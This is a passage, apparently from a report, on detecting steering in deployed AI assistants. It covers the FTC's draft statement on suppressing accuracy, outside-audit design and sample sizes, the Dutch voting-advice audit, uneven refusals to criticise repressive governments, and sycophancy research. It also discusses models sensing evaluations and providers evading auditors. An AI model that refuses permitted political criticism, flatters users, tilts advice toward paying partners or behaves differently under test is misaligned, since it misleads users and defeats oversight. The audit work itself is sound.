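The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) began with a December 2025 executive order, in which President Trump told the agency to explain how Section 5 affects state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order allowed 90 days (Moriarty, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026). The commissioners took more than six months, then voted 2–0 to publish a draft and invite comments until 31 July (FTC, 2026).

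The FTC's theory starts from the view that AI companies, through their marketing and by selling a tool for solving problems, have implicitly promised consumers that their systems aim for the best output the technology allows. Consumers rely on this promise. The draft, according to the law firm Steptoe, cites one developer's finding that people accept AI outputs without further checking more than 90% of the time. A company that deliberately steers outputs towards an objective users neither asked for nor expect is therefore likely to be deceiving them, whatever its motive.

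This describes the savings example very well if the tilt is deliberate. The saver asked for a good account, and the assistant was also trying to win business for the partner. But the FTC was mostly thinking of politics. It gives the example of a developer that secretly trains a model to distort facts to correct "historical injustices", and its announcement focuses on "ideological" objectives.

The FTC makes an exception for hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce because of technical limitations. These do not breach Section 5 by themselves, though a company can still breach it by deceiving people about how often they occur. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) calls the distinction sensible and wants the FTC to expand it, though the comment is otherwise critical. A company should not be liable for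 deception every time its model gets a date wrong.

The line between error and design is not always clear, however. ZwillGen points out that developers choose how readily a model guesses and how readily it expresses uncertainty, so the rate of hallucination is partly a design decision. More importantly, a tilt that training produced by accident fits neither category, because it is systematic but nobody designed it. The FTC's theory targets intentional steering, so the savers would probably have no claim under it if the 23% were an accident. A provider that discovered the accident and kept quiet would be in a weaker position, because leaving the tilt in place would then be a choice.

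A company can avoid liability for deception by disclosing what its system is designed to do, but small print is not enough. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that the more a system departs from what users would expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be. Disclosing beside every recommendation that the assistant favors partner banks would probably satisfy the FTC, but it might not reduce savers' losses much, since labels had little effect in the bookshop.

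### Accurate by whose standard?

Many critics deny that there is anything to measure "suppression" against. ZwillGen argues that a model has no natural state for developers to corrupt, because it is the product of design choices from the start. In a joint comment, the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) agree that no unaltered baseline exists. They accept that a single fact in an answer can be right or wrong, but compare calling a whole model "accurate" to calling a search engine's algorithm accurate. Even the FTC concedes, in a passage quoted by the privacy association IAPP, that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy with goals such as succinctness and clarity. Sayyed adds that there is no best output for the agency to find when a user asks for advice about a marriage.

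These objections are right about accuracy in general, but they do not excuse the savings assistant. The engineer who deletes the hidden instruction can compare the same model with and without that one line. She does not need a natural model or the best savings account to do this, and the comparison works however many design choices went into everything else. It works much less well for values that developers build in throughout training, which include most of the FTC's political examples.

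The critics also dispute the claim that removing bias makes a system less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center does so on behalf of low-income clients in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. ZwillGen gives the example of early facial recognition systems, which matched white men's faces well and other people's badly. Developers made these systems more accurate overall by correcting the disparity. If the uncorrected system had been used as the baseline, this improvement would have counted as a distortion.

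Sayyed instead objects that the FTC assumed the implied promise when it should have proved it. The agency relies on slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which deception law normally treats as puffery, boasts that nobody takes literally. The 90% figure shows that people rely on AI, but not what they believe about how companies train it. Sayyed wants surveys or similar evidence for each company's claims. He also notes that the draft's main support for the idea that companies secretly train models to distort facts is one news report of an employee's remarks. Evidence of what people expect should be fairly easy to collect for commercial steering. The FTC could show people a chatbot's savings advice and ask whether they would expect a bank to have paid for it.

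The draft's vagueness makes the free-speech problem worse. Arnold & Porter expect companies to object that the FTC has not clearly defined terms such as "accuracy", "objectivity" and "ideological objectives". The FTC admits in a footnote that it may be hard to decide what counts as bias. Yet its examples all concern steering in one political direction, and it exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce legally unprotected content. Sayyed argues that an undisclosed refusal also steers a user away from her objective, so the same rule should cover undisclosed refusals and political steering unless there is evidence that people expect one and not the other.

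Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF go further and call the draft unconstitutional. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about what to display as protected expression. They imagine an agency ordering newspapers to drop any undisclosed ideological aim or print a permanent disclaimer, and warn that a future commission could use the same power against a model's answers on vaccines or climate science. The Supreme Court has not decided how far *Moody* extends to AI outputs. As Arnold & Porter suggest, the FTC would probably reply that it is policing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect.

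That reply is convincing for the partner bank but much less so for a model's account of history. A newspaper that secretly took a bank's money to recommend its accounts would get little sympathy. The same difference affects compulsory disclosure, which American courts accept most readily when it is "purely factual and uncontroversial". "This bank pays us" is factual, but requiring a company to say that it has put ideology before truth would force it to endorse the government's opinion of its product.

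The critics offer narrower alternatives. The three advocacy groups suggest requiring companies to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. These prompts already exist, so companies would not have to describe their own motives, and the groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some degree of prompt transparency. Publishing the prompts would reveal a hidden instruction about a partner bank, but not a bias introduced in training. ZwillGen prefers the established rule that a company must have evidence for its claims. If a provider promised that adverts do not affect its answers, the FTC could demand the tests behind that promise. This seems more useful because it applies however the bias arose, though a provider could avoid it by promising less.

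### The dispute over state laws

The draft also targets Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the state revised in May 2026. The FTC argues that the new version could still make AI companies liable for discrimination that results from their customers' use of their products. A company might alter its model's outputs to reduce that risk. If it did so without telling users, the FTC would regard this as deception and would not accept obeying state law as a defence. The agency adds that federal law pre-empts (overrides) a state law that requires companies to deceive consumers.

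State Attorneys General (2026), who enforce their own states' consumer laws, urged the FTC not to adopt the statement and rejected its premise that AI outputs are inherently neutral. The International Center for Law & Economics thinks pre-emption of this kind fits the FTC Act poorly and suggests the agency may mean only that compliance with state law is no defence. The best argument against the FTC comes from its own draft. If adequate disclosure prevents deception, a company can adjust its model to comply with Colorado's law, tell users, and so obey both governments. The FTC could still argue that state laws obstruct federal policy by encouraging changes that are difficult to disclose fully, but that is a much weaker claim than saying a state requires companies to lie.

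At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed, with no effective date. There is no sign that the FTC had finalised it by early December. Even a final version would not bind companies or courts. If a provider has made no promise about partner banks, the FTC would still have to persuade a judge that savers reasonably took the provider's silence to mean that no bank was paying for the advice.

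## Testing a deployed assistant from outside

Anyone with an account can question a deployed assistant, so a journalist or a consumer group can look for steering without the provider's permission. In an *outside audit*, the tester analyses the assistant's answers to test questions, with no access to its internals. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) sort auditors by how much they can see. A company's own teams can inspect everything, and regulators and trusted third parties usually get at least partial access. Outside researchers, civil society groups and users see only inputs and outputs. Their audits can show that an assistant's answers are slanted and by how much, but they can seldom show the cause.

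### From a suspicion to a result

The tester writes down a precise hypothesis before she collects any answers, such as "The assistant names the partner bank as its best choice more often than it would if the same account had another bank's name." This commits her to one count and one baseline. With a vaguer hypothesis, such as "The assistant favours its partner", she could count mentions, first places or warm descriptions and then report whichever looked worst. She also fixes the number of answers and the statistical test, and files the plan with a public registry so that nobody can accuse her of adjusting it afterwards.

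Two analysts can draw opposite conclusions from the same data if they have not agreed on a criterion. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American criminal courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica argued that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk more often than other defendants. The developer replied that COMPAS satisfied a different definition of fairness.

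The tester then needs questions like the ones real savers ask. Few people type only "Which savings account should I choose?" Most also mention details, such as the car they are saving for or their distrust of online banks. She can adapt questions from money forums or from public collections of chatbot conversations. If she invents them all herself, her result may hold only for questions she would think of. She can multiply a three-point tilt by a million users only if her mix of questions resembles theirs, or if she weights the answers to correct for the difference.

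She turns each question into a matched pair, two versions that differ only in the detail under test. In the name swap, only the banks' names change. She also varies the order in which the accounts appear, because a model may be more likely to pick whichever comes first.

Then she asks the questions through ordinary consumer accounts. Developers' interfaces are cheaper and easier to automate, but they may lack the standing instructions, web search and advertising of the consumer app. If the provider put its instruction about the partner bank only in the app, a test through the developers' interface would miss it. She should ask each question in a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones, and send both halves of a pair at about the same time so that an update during the test affects them equally. She should also save every answer with its date, because a company can remove the evidence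 quickly, as WhatsApp did with its hidden instructions.

The next step is coding, which means turning each answer into data. Software can find a bank's name, but a reader has to judge which of three banks an answer recommends. As with the checklist for omissions, the coders should not know which version they are reading. A language model can code thousands of answers, provided the tester checks a few hundred of them against human judgements.

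If the difference passes the test she chose in advance, she repeats the exercise with fresh questions, and again after each major update, because a finding about October's model may not hold in December. Repetition can also hint at the cause, since a tilt that appears the week a partnership begins is more suspicious than one that was there all along.

### How many answers a tester needs

The tester has to choose how often she is willing to be wrong. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of reporting a tilt that does not exist (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power). Suppose she knows that an untilted model would recommend the partner bank exactly 20% of the time, and wants to detect a true rate of 23%. The number of answers she needs is

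n = [1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80) + 0.84 × √(0.23 × 0.77)]² ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,440.

The square roots measure how much individual answers vary at each rate, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. In 1,440 answers, an untilted assistant would recommend the partner 288 times on average. Its count would reach 318 or higher by chance only about one time in 40, because the other half of the 5% covers unusually low counts. The tilted assistant would average 331 recommendations and reach 318 four times out of five.

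An outsider rarely knows the 20% baseline. If she compares two versions of an assistant, she has to estimate both rates, so chance affects both estimates and she needs about 2,940 answers from each version. The name swap needs fewer answers because its baseline is known to be 50%. Detecting the four-point name effect in the earlier example would take about 1,220.

These numbers are enough to show that a tilt exists, but not to measure it well. If the tester collects 2,940 answers per version and finds a gap of exactly 3 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 5.1 points. For a million savers, that means 9,000 to 51,000 people diverted and $450,000 to $2.55 million in losses. To narrow the count to within 3,000 people either way, she would need about 144,000 answers from each version. The smaller audit might convince a court that the provider had tilted its answers, but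 leave the court unable to determine how much the provider should pay.

A small tilt is also easy to miss. Detecting a one-point tilt would take almost nine times as many answers as detecting a three-point tilt, yet a one-point tilt would still divert 10,000 savers and cost them $500,000 in total. A provider that passes an audit of 2,940 answers per version has shown only that any tilt is probably not much larger than three points.

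### Repeats, categories and coding errors

The basic calculation assumes that the answers are independent, that the tester has a single hypothesis and that the coders make no mistakes. The table shows the effect of changing these assumptions one at a time, for a comparison between 20% and 23%.

| Situation | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| Independent answers, one hypothesis, perfect coding | 2,940 |
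| Coders misread 5% of partner recommendations and 5% of other answers | 3,970 |
| 200 product categories, with a correction for multiple tests | 7,600 per category |
| 20 repeats of each question, with different questions for each version | 19,700 |
| 20 repeats of each question, with the same questions for both versions | 2,060 |

Repeating a question adds little new information. An assistant may give a saver who hates online banks the same recommendation nearly every time, while its recommendations to another saver may vary. The within-question correlation measures how similar repeated answers are. It is 0 if answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different ones, and 1 if they are always the same. With 20 repeats per question and a correlation of 0.3, a test needs 1 + (19 × 0.3) = 6.7 times as many answers as it would if they were all independent. Twenty answers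 to one question therefore provide about as much information as three independent answers, and even a thousand would be equivalent to no more than 3.3. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore ask many questions a few times each.

The increase is that large only when the two versions receive different questions. If both receive the same ones, a question that strongly favours the partner does so in both versions, and its effect cancels out when the tester compares them. The tester then needs fewer answers than if all of them were independent. The 2,060 figure is optimistic, though, because it assumes that the tilt adds three points to every question. A tilt might add twenty points for undecided savers and nothing for the rest. If its size varied between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the requirement would rise to about 3,800. Matched pairs are still worth building because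 they remove most of the penalty for repeats.

Testing many product categories produces false alarms. A consumer group that tests 200 categories at the 5% level should expect about ten, even if the assistant tilts none of them. About five of these would seem to favour the partner, enough for the group to publish a false accusation. The Bonferroni correction avoids this by dividing the 5% among the tests, so that each category is tested at 0.025%. That raises the requirement to 7,600 answers per version in every category, or some 3 million altogether, before allowing for repeats. Screening the categories at 5% and then retesting the suspicious ones with fresh questions usually takes fewer answers. The second round would clear nearly all the false alarms, although the group would also miss more of the real tilts.

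Coding errors make a real tilt look smaller. Suppose the coders recognise 95% of partner recommendations and correctly reject 95% of other answers. They would record a true rate of 23% as 25.7% and a true rate of 20% as 23%, so a three-point gap would shrink to 2.7 points. Comparing the recorded rate with a known baseline is riskier. If the baseline is 20%, these coders would record 23% for an assistant with no tilt, and the tester could mistake their errors for the three-point tilt she is looking for. Comparing two versions of the assistant avoids this mistake if the coders make the same errors on both. Otherwise, the tester has to estimate the error rates from a sample she knows is coded correctly and adjust for them.

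### Monitoring an assistant over time

A fixed audit covers only the period when the tester ran it. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that auditors should instead monitor deployed systems continuously and estimate each breach of a stated limit under uncertainty. Their paper is a research proposal, but the statistical methods for a simple case like the savings example already exist.

A consumer group that tests a new batch of answers each week at the 5% significance level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the assistant never tilts its answers. Testing all the answers collected so far is better, but doing so ten times still raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%.

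A sequential test lets the group check the results after every answer. The score starts at 1. Each time the assistant recommends the partner, the group multiplies the score by 1.15, because that answer is 1.15 times as likely at a rate of 23% as at 20%. After any other answer, it multiplies the score by 0.9625, which is 0.77 divided by 0.80. If the true rate is 20%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, however long the monitoring continues. The group can therefore raise the alarm as soon as the score reaches 20.

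If the assistant's true rate of recommending the partner is 23%, the test takes about 1,100 answers on average, although an unlucky run could need 3,000. At 30%, 200 answers would usually be enough. The test's main advantage is that it can stop early, since savers lose money for as long as the assistant favors the partner.

One weakness is that the score falls while answers are untilted, so a tilt that begins later takes longer to detect. After 1,000 untilted answers, the score would typically have fallen to about 0.07, and the group would then need around 2,100 answers to catch a new tilt. The group could instead reset the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1. This catches new tilts sooner, but it also makes a false alarm certain eventually, so the group has to decide how often it can tolerate one. An alarm from this version is a good reason to begin a full audit, but it wouldn't be strong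 enough evidence to base a lawsuit on.

### The Dutch test of voting advice

A public authority has already run a similar outside audit, on voting advice instead of savings accounts. Shortly before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority announced that chatbots gave unreliable and biased voting advice. Its press release, *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), compares four chatbots with two established online voting tools, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. These tools ask voters about political statements and show them which parties' positions are closest to their own. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, according to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025).

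The authority published the full design and results in a special edition of its regular report on algorithms and summarised them in the next report, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). It used statements from the two tools to build synthetic voters whose views matched those of a particular party. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report that there were 200 for each party in parliament. The authority then asked the chatbots for each voter's top three parties and checked whether the advice fitted the profile, using the party that suited the voter best as a baseline.

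Either Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom (PVV) on the right or the green and labour alliance GroenLinks-PvdA on the left came first in over 56% of cases. Some other parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first, even when the voter's views matched theirs exactly. The authority calls this a "vacuum cleaner effect", in which one party on each side draws in the voters around it.

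The authority's sample had equal numbers of voters for each of the fifteen parties that had won seats at the previous election. Perfect advice would therefore put any given two parties first in only about 13% of cases, compared with the 56% observed. A chatbot's defender could question how the voting tools interpret the parties' programmes, but no reasonable dispute about that would explain a gap of more than 40 points.

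The same feature means the 56% does not describe real voters. The two favoured parties were forecast to win the most seats, so they would have been the right answer for a much larger share of real voters than of synthetic ones. To estimate how many people would get unsuitable advice, a researcher would have to weight the profiles by each party's support and know who asks chatbots how to vote.

The average also hides differences between the chatbots. In one, the two parties came first more than 80% of the time. If each chatbot answered equally often, the other three must have averaged about 48%. Holding a particular provider to account would require the figure for that provider's chatbot.

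The authority did not find that any provider meant to favour a party. It attributes the problem to how chatbots work, including their reliance on unverifiable training data and on web pages that may be wrong or out of date. Joost van der Burgt, the project manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that it is perhaps unsurprising for a chatbot to pick a party that fits the user's side of the spectrum and "seems like a safe choice". This explanation is plausible, especially since four companies' products showed a similar pattern, but the test could not confirm it. The advice still meets this discussion's definition of steering, which does not require intent.

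The authority could also check providers' claims about their own products. Its 2026 report notes that providers had said they were taking measures to stop chatbots from giving voting advice, and that these measures often did not work. An outsider can test whether such measures work without knowing why they fail.

Later reports describe similar results. NL Times reported in March 2026 that the Dutch regulator had warned of chatbots ignoring local parties before the municipal elections. In Denmark, the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes an analysis in which ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties. The ballots and parties were different, so these are not strict replications, but they make it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one election.

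### Refusals that follow a government's speech laws

Van der Burgt wants chatbots to refuse to give voting advice, as they refuse to help people make weapons. But refusals can be uneven too, and a user who is refused can't see that the assistant would have granted the same request about another country.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) looks for this pattern. The Board is a body of experts that reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. Its researchers asked ten widely used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write material critical of governments and leaders around the world. The researchers used seven questions, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

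Suzor reports in *An Export We Don't Want* that the models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was one of five repressive governments (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) as when it was one of five permissive ones (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Associated Press's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which would write a pamphlet criticising President Trump or King Charles but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

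The comparison between the British and Thai kings rules out the explanation that Claude avoids criticising all monarchs. It does not isolate the effect of speech laws, because Thailand differs from Britain in many other ways. A model might refuse because its developer feared legal trouble, to protect a user who could go to prison, or because the text it learned from rarely criticises the Thai king. Suzor, a Board member, concludes that the models are "somehow reflecting" repressive countries' restrictions. The Board's summary rightly leaves open whether this is deliberate, saying that it happens "whether through intentional design choices or not".

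Asking each question more often would add little, for the same reason as in the savings example. The comparison is between five repressive governments and five permissive ones. Ten governments can be split into two equal groups in 252 ways, so even if every repressive government drew more refusals than every permissive one, chance alone would produce that split once in 252 times. This would be good evidence, but a single exception would weaken it considerably. A larger study should add governments before repeats.

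Refusing to help users criticize a government does a different kind of harm from losing a saver $50. A user in London who wants a leaflet for a protest outside the Thai embassy can write it herself or try another model. But if most leading models refuse, criticism of some governments becomes slightly harder to write everywhere, including in countries where it is legal.

### Answers that change with the user

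An assistant may also treat some users differently from others. *AI Pandering* (2026) reports an audit of ChatGPT and Grok in which other language models simulated the users. Each simulated user had a political persona, which it revealed through the conversation without stating its ideology. The multi-turn conversations covered immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety.

Both assistants adapted to the ideology they inferred. They changed how much they agreed with the user and how confidently they stated the same facts, and they recommended different news sources to different personas. In 60–90% of conversations, they moved towards the view the user had started with. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for extreme personas. In some conversations, the assistant encouraged the user to act on her views.

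A high rate of convergence is not always a fault, since an assistant should agree with a user who is right. The changes in confidence are more troubling. The evidence on whether a vaccine is safe does not depend on who asks, so if two users hear different levels of confidence, at least one must be getting a misleading answer. There is some doubt about how common this is, because the users were simulated and real people may reveal less about themselves. The researchers also searched a public collection of real conversations for a related pattern, in which assistants adopt the user's framing.

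The results seem to conflict with those of Pradhan and colleagues, who found that models criticised users more one-sidedly when the users disagreed with them. The two studies set up their conversations differently, and both findings could be true. An assistant might give way to most users but resist more when it has a strong leaning.

An audit that measures only the average tilt can miss tilts that affect particular groups. If an assistant moves its answers five points to the left for left-leaning users and five points to the right for right-leaning ones, an audit with equal numbers of both will find nothing. In the savings example, the average tilt of three points might consist of six points for inexperienced savers and none for everyone else. A tester who suspected this could examine inexperienced savers alone and would need only about 770 independent answers per version, roughly a quarter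 of the original number. She would have to choose the group in advance, because trying twenty groups and reporting the worst one would recreate the problem of the 200 categories.

The questions in a matched pair must also have the same persona. If the questions about the partner bank sound like a nervous beginner's and the questions about its rival sound like an accountant's, the tester may mistake the assistant's response to the person for a response to the bank.

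### Assistants that behave differently under test

An assistant that adapts to its users might also adapt to an auditor. The best-known precedent is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected official laboratory tests and ran the emissions controls fully during them. On the road, some models emitted many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the scandal as an example of how companies can engineer their benchmark results. Researchers in the United States began to expose the deception when they fitted cars with portable equipment and measured their emissions on ordinary roads.

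An assistant could behave differently under testing in two ways. The provider might recognise the tester's accounts and give them cleaner answers, which would closely resemble what Volkswagen did. Or the model might infer from a conversation that it is being tested and change its behaviour, without anyone at the company planning it.

There is some evidence that models suspect they are being tested. The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a leading model considered in nearly every case that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* explains that the safety of advanced systems increasingly depends on people's ability to audit them before release and monitor them in use.

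That finding is less alarming for consumer audits than it sounds. A model that detects signs of a test does not necessarily behave differently. Alignment evaluations also tend to involve unusual situations, such as an opportunity to break a rule unobserved, whereas a good audit question about savings looks like those thousands of other people ask. Stilted questions, or the same question sent 20 times in a row, would be more worrying. Realistic wording therefore makes the audit harder to detect and its results more representative.

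A tilt is harder to detect if the provider deliberately looks for auditors. If it recognises half of the tester's conversations and removes the tilt from them, the average gap falls from 3 points to 1.5, and the tester needs about four times as many answers to detect it. If it recognises all of them, no number of answers will help. The tester can make recognition harder by recruiting volunteers to ask the questions from accounts they already use, and she can compare their answers with those from her own accounts. Suppose the assistant recommends the partner 23% of the time on the volunteers' accounts but only 20% of the time on accounts the provider could identify as a tester's. The difference might have an innocent cause, because long-standing accounts have memories and settings that new ones lack. But if it remained after the tester had matched those, it would be some of the best evidence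 of intent an outsider could find.

A provider that recognised an audit would want to hide any steering, not create it, so a well-run audit that finds steering is just as convincing even if the provider might have detected the test. An audit that finds nothing is weaker evidence, especially if the provider knew when it would take place. The most direct way to check such a result is to examine the answers that real users received, just as the researchers tested Volkswagen's cars on the road.

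## Evidence from real conversations

Examining the answers real users received can check an audit that found nothing, and it can also reveal harms that test questions never trigger. A careful tester opens a new conversation for every question, but many users return for months to an assistant that draws on what they have already told it. If an assistant favours the partner bank only when a user's past conversations show anxiety about money, a tester using fresh accounts will not detect the bias.

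### What test questions miss

A user's history can change an assistant's advice considerably. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The researchers then gave five models requests for personal advice, with and without the students' histories, and had another model judge whether the replies were too agreeable. Adding a memory profile, a short summary of what a user has revealed, increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change.

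*PersistBench* (2026) made the reverse comparison and found that switching memory off substantially reduced flattery in all five models it tested this way, though a failure rate of about 30% remained. Both experiments concern agreement with the user, not commercial steering, but they show that a test with an empty memory may measure a noticeably different assistant from the one people use.

The same problem appears outside the laboratory. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) had 800 real users of ChatGPT and Gemini ask set questions through their own accounts, and the results differed meaningfully from those of tests without memory. Testing through developers' interfaces makes the problem worse because those interfaces lack the long-term memory feature, as *FORGETMENOT* (2026) notes. Its researchers had to log in to consumer websites by hand and then let software operate the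 browser.

Testers can give their accounts an artificial history. Accounts that follow fixed scripts imitate people poorly, so *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes having AI agents build that history. But even a good imitation includes only the habits someone thought to include. Testers can instead start from what happened to actual users, using their own reports, conversations they donate, or the company's records.

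### Pooling users' reports

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users began complaining online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that the complaints worked without a formal reporting system partly because the replies were easy to mock on social media. A less obvious fault might never have attracted attention.

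Under their proposal, first posted in 2025, people would report specific experiences with a named AI system, and an administrator would pool the reports over time. Certain patterns would trigger action, such as an investigation or a return to the previous model. The administrator could be the provider, an organisation that uses the product, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. A provider can fix the problem quickly but can also hide the findings. An outsider can apply public pressure but knows little beyond the reports and may run out of money.

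Pooling matters because one bad answer proves very little. Dai and colleagues contrast two American systems. The consumer finance regulator forwards each complaint in its database to the company concerned, which must respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action that came from patterns across complaints. VAERS, the reporting system for vaccines, is used to find reactions that appear unusually often. It has helped identify several side effects, even though a single report rarely establishes that a vaccine caused the reaction.

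Drug-safety researchers often look for such patterns with the *proportional reporting ratio*. It compares how large a share of the reports about one product mention a given problem with the share for all other products. Suppose a pool of 10,000 reports about assistants includes 120 from users who say that nobody told them where they could complain:

| Reports about | No complaint route mentioned | Other problems | Total |
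|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other assistants | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

The ratio is (30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (90 ÷ 9,000), or 3% ÷ 1%, which is 3. Its 95% confidence interval comes from

exp[ln 3 ± 1.96 × √(1/30 − 1/1,000 + 1/90 − 1/9,000)],

and runs from about 2.0 to 4.5. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives a common rule for flagging a result: at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic (a measure of departure from chance) of at least 4. The chi-square here is about 29, so this assistant easily qualifies.

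The ratio does not mean that the assistant is three times as likely to leave out the complaint route, because nobody has counted the conversations in which it did or didn't. Suppose half of the 1,000 reports were about a login fault. If the company had fixed that fault before anyone complained, the same 30 reports would make up 6% of the remaining 500, and the ratio would be 6, although the assistant's advice had not changed.

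Two products may also draw different reports because their users differ. In the World Health Organization's database, *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) found 36 reports of stunted growth after polio vaccination, against an expected 11. But polio vaccine goes mostly to small children, the group in which doctors notice stunted growth. Among children from 28 days to 2 years old, there were 34 reports against an expected 31. Similarly, a customer-support chatbot will attract more reports about complaint routes than a homework helper because more of its users have something to complain about, so it is fairer to compare it with other support chatbots.

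Publicity distorts the ratio too. Fusaroli and colleagues found only one report linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with autism up to 1998, but 42 in 1999, after a fraudulent paper claimed a connection. Publicity about one product can also hide a problem with another. If a news story prompted 300 extra reports about a rival's missing complaint route, the share for the other assistants would rise from 1% to 4.2%, and the ratio for the first assistant would fall from 3 to 0.7. A high ratio is therefore a good reason to test that assistant with the omission checklist, but it isn't evidence that the assistant would fail, and a low ratio doesn't rule out a problem.

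Most harms also go unreported. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that only 5–10% of adverse drug reactions reach the authorities. Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study in which the national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction.

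Unlike those patients, who knew they were ill, the 30,000 diverted savers don't know they have anything to report. If a newspaper exposed the partnership, all 230,000 people who received the recommendation might then file reports, including the 200,000 whom the tilt did not affect.

Reporting also takes more effort for some users than for others. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that people whose views and circumstances differ from a system's defaults will have to correct it more often and reveal more about themselves to do so. The model incident form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has fields for the model version and deployment settings, which few users know. A report button inside the app could reduce the work by filling these in automatically.

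### Conversations that users donate

Users can also hand over conversations in which they noticed nothing wrong. Under the GDPR, people can request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, including their past chats with an assistant. In *data donation*, they give that copy to researchers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used this method to collect 138,000 conversations from 300 people. The participants were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and each received $5 for their conversations, plus smaller sums for a survey and other files.

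The donated conversations went back to December 2022, but collection began only in July 2025. For most of that period, the study could not have influenced what people typed, and the provider could not have recognised their questions as a test. Donated histories are therefore a useful check on a company that might give auditors better answers than it gives ordinary users. The files also recorded when each message was sent and which model replied, so researchers can compare answers before and after an update.

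Long histories can reveal gradual changes. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which users took up at least one of ChatGPT's own suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. They call this steering, but their definition covers any follow-up question or offer that the user accepts, including ones that can be helpful, such as an offer to turn savings advice into a monthly budget. The labels also came from a language model that was 75% accurate on this task. The finding shows that assistants increasingly influence the direction of conversations, but it doesn't show that this influence is harmful.

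The main weakness of data donation is that donors are not typical users. Participants in this study needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Of the 300 participants, 61% were men and only four were 65 or older. A tilt that mainly affected retired people or occasional users would barely show up.

Many people who are willing to donate data never finish the process. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, cite a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing but only a third of those succeeded, roughly a quarter of the whole group. People who trusted researchers were more likely to complete the donation.

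People who donate their chats may also differ from those who don't in ways directly relevant to the harm. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their chats from Character.AI, an AI companion service, with participants who did not. Single people and long-standing users were more likely to donate, while people with higher well-being and those who used the service most intensively were less likely. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each person was to donate and uses that to correct the results, but the correction depends on having measured the right characteristics.

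Selection can be harder to see than this. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared 425 donors with 342 people who did not donate and found little difference in their ChatGPT use. All of them were already established ChatGPT users, so the comparison does not show that the donors resembled the wider public.

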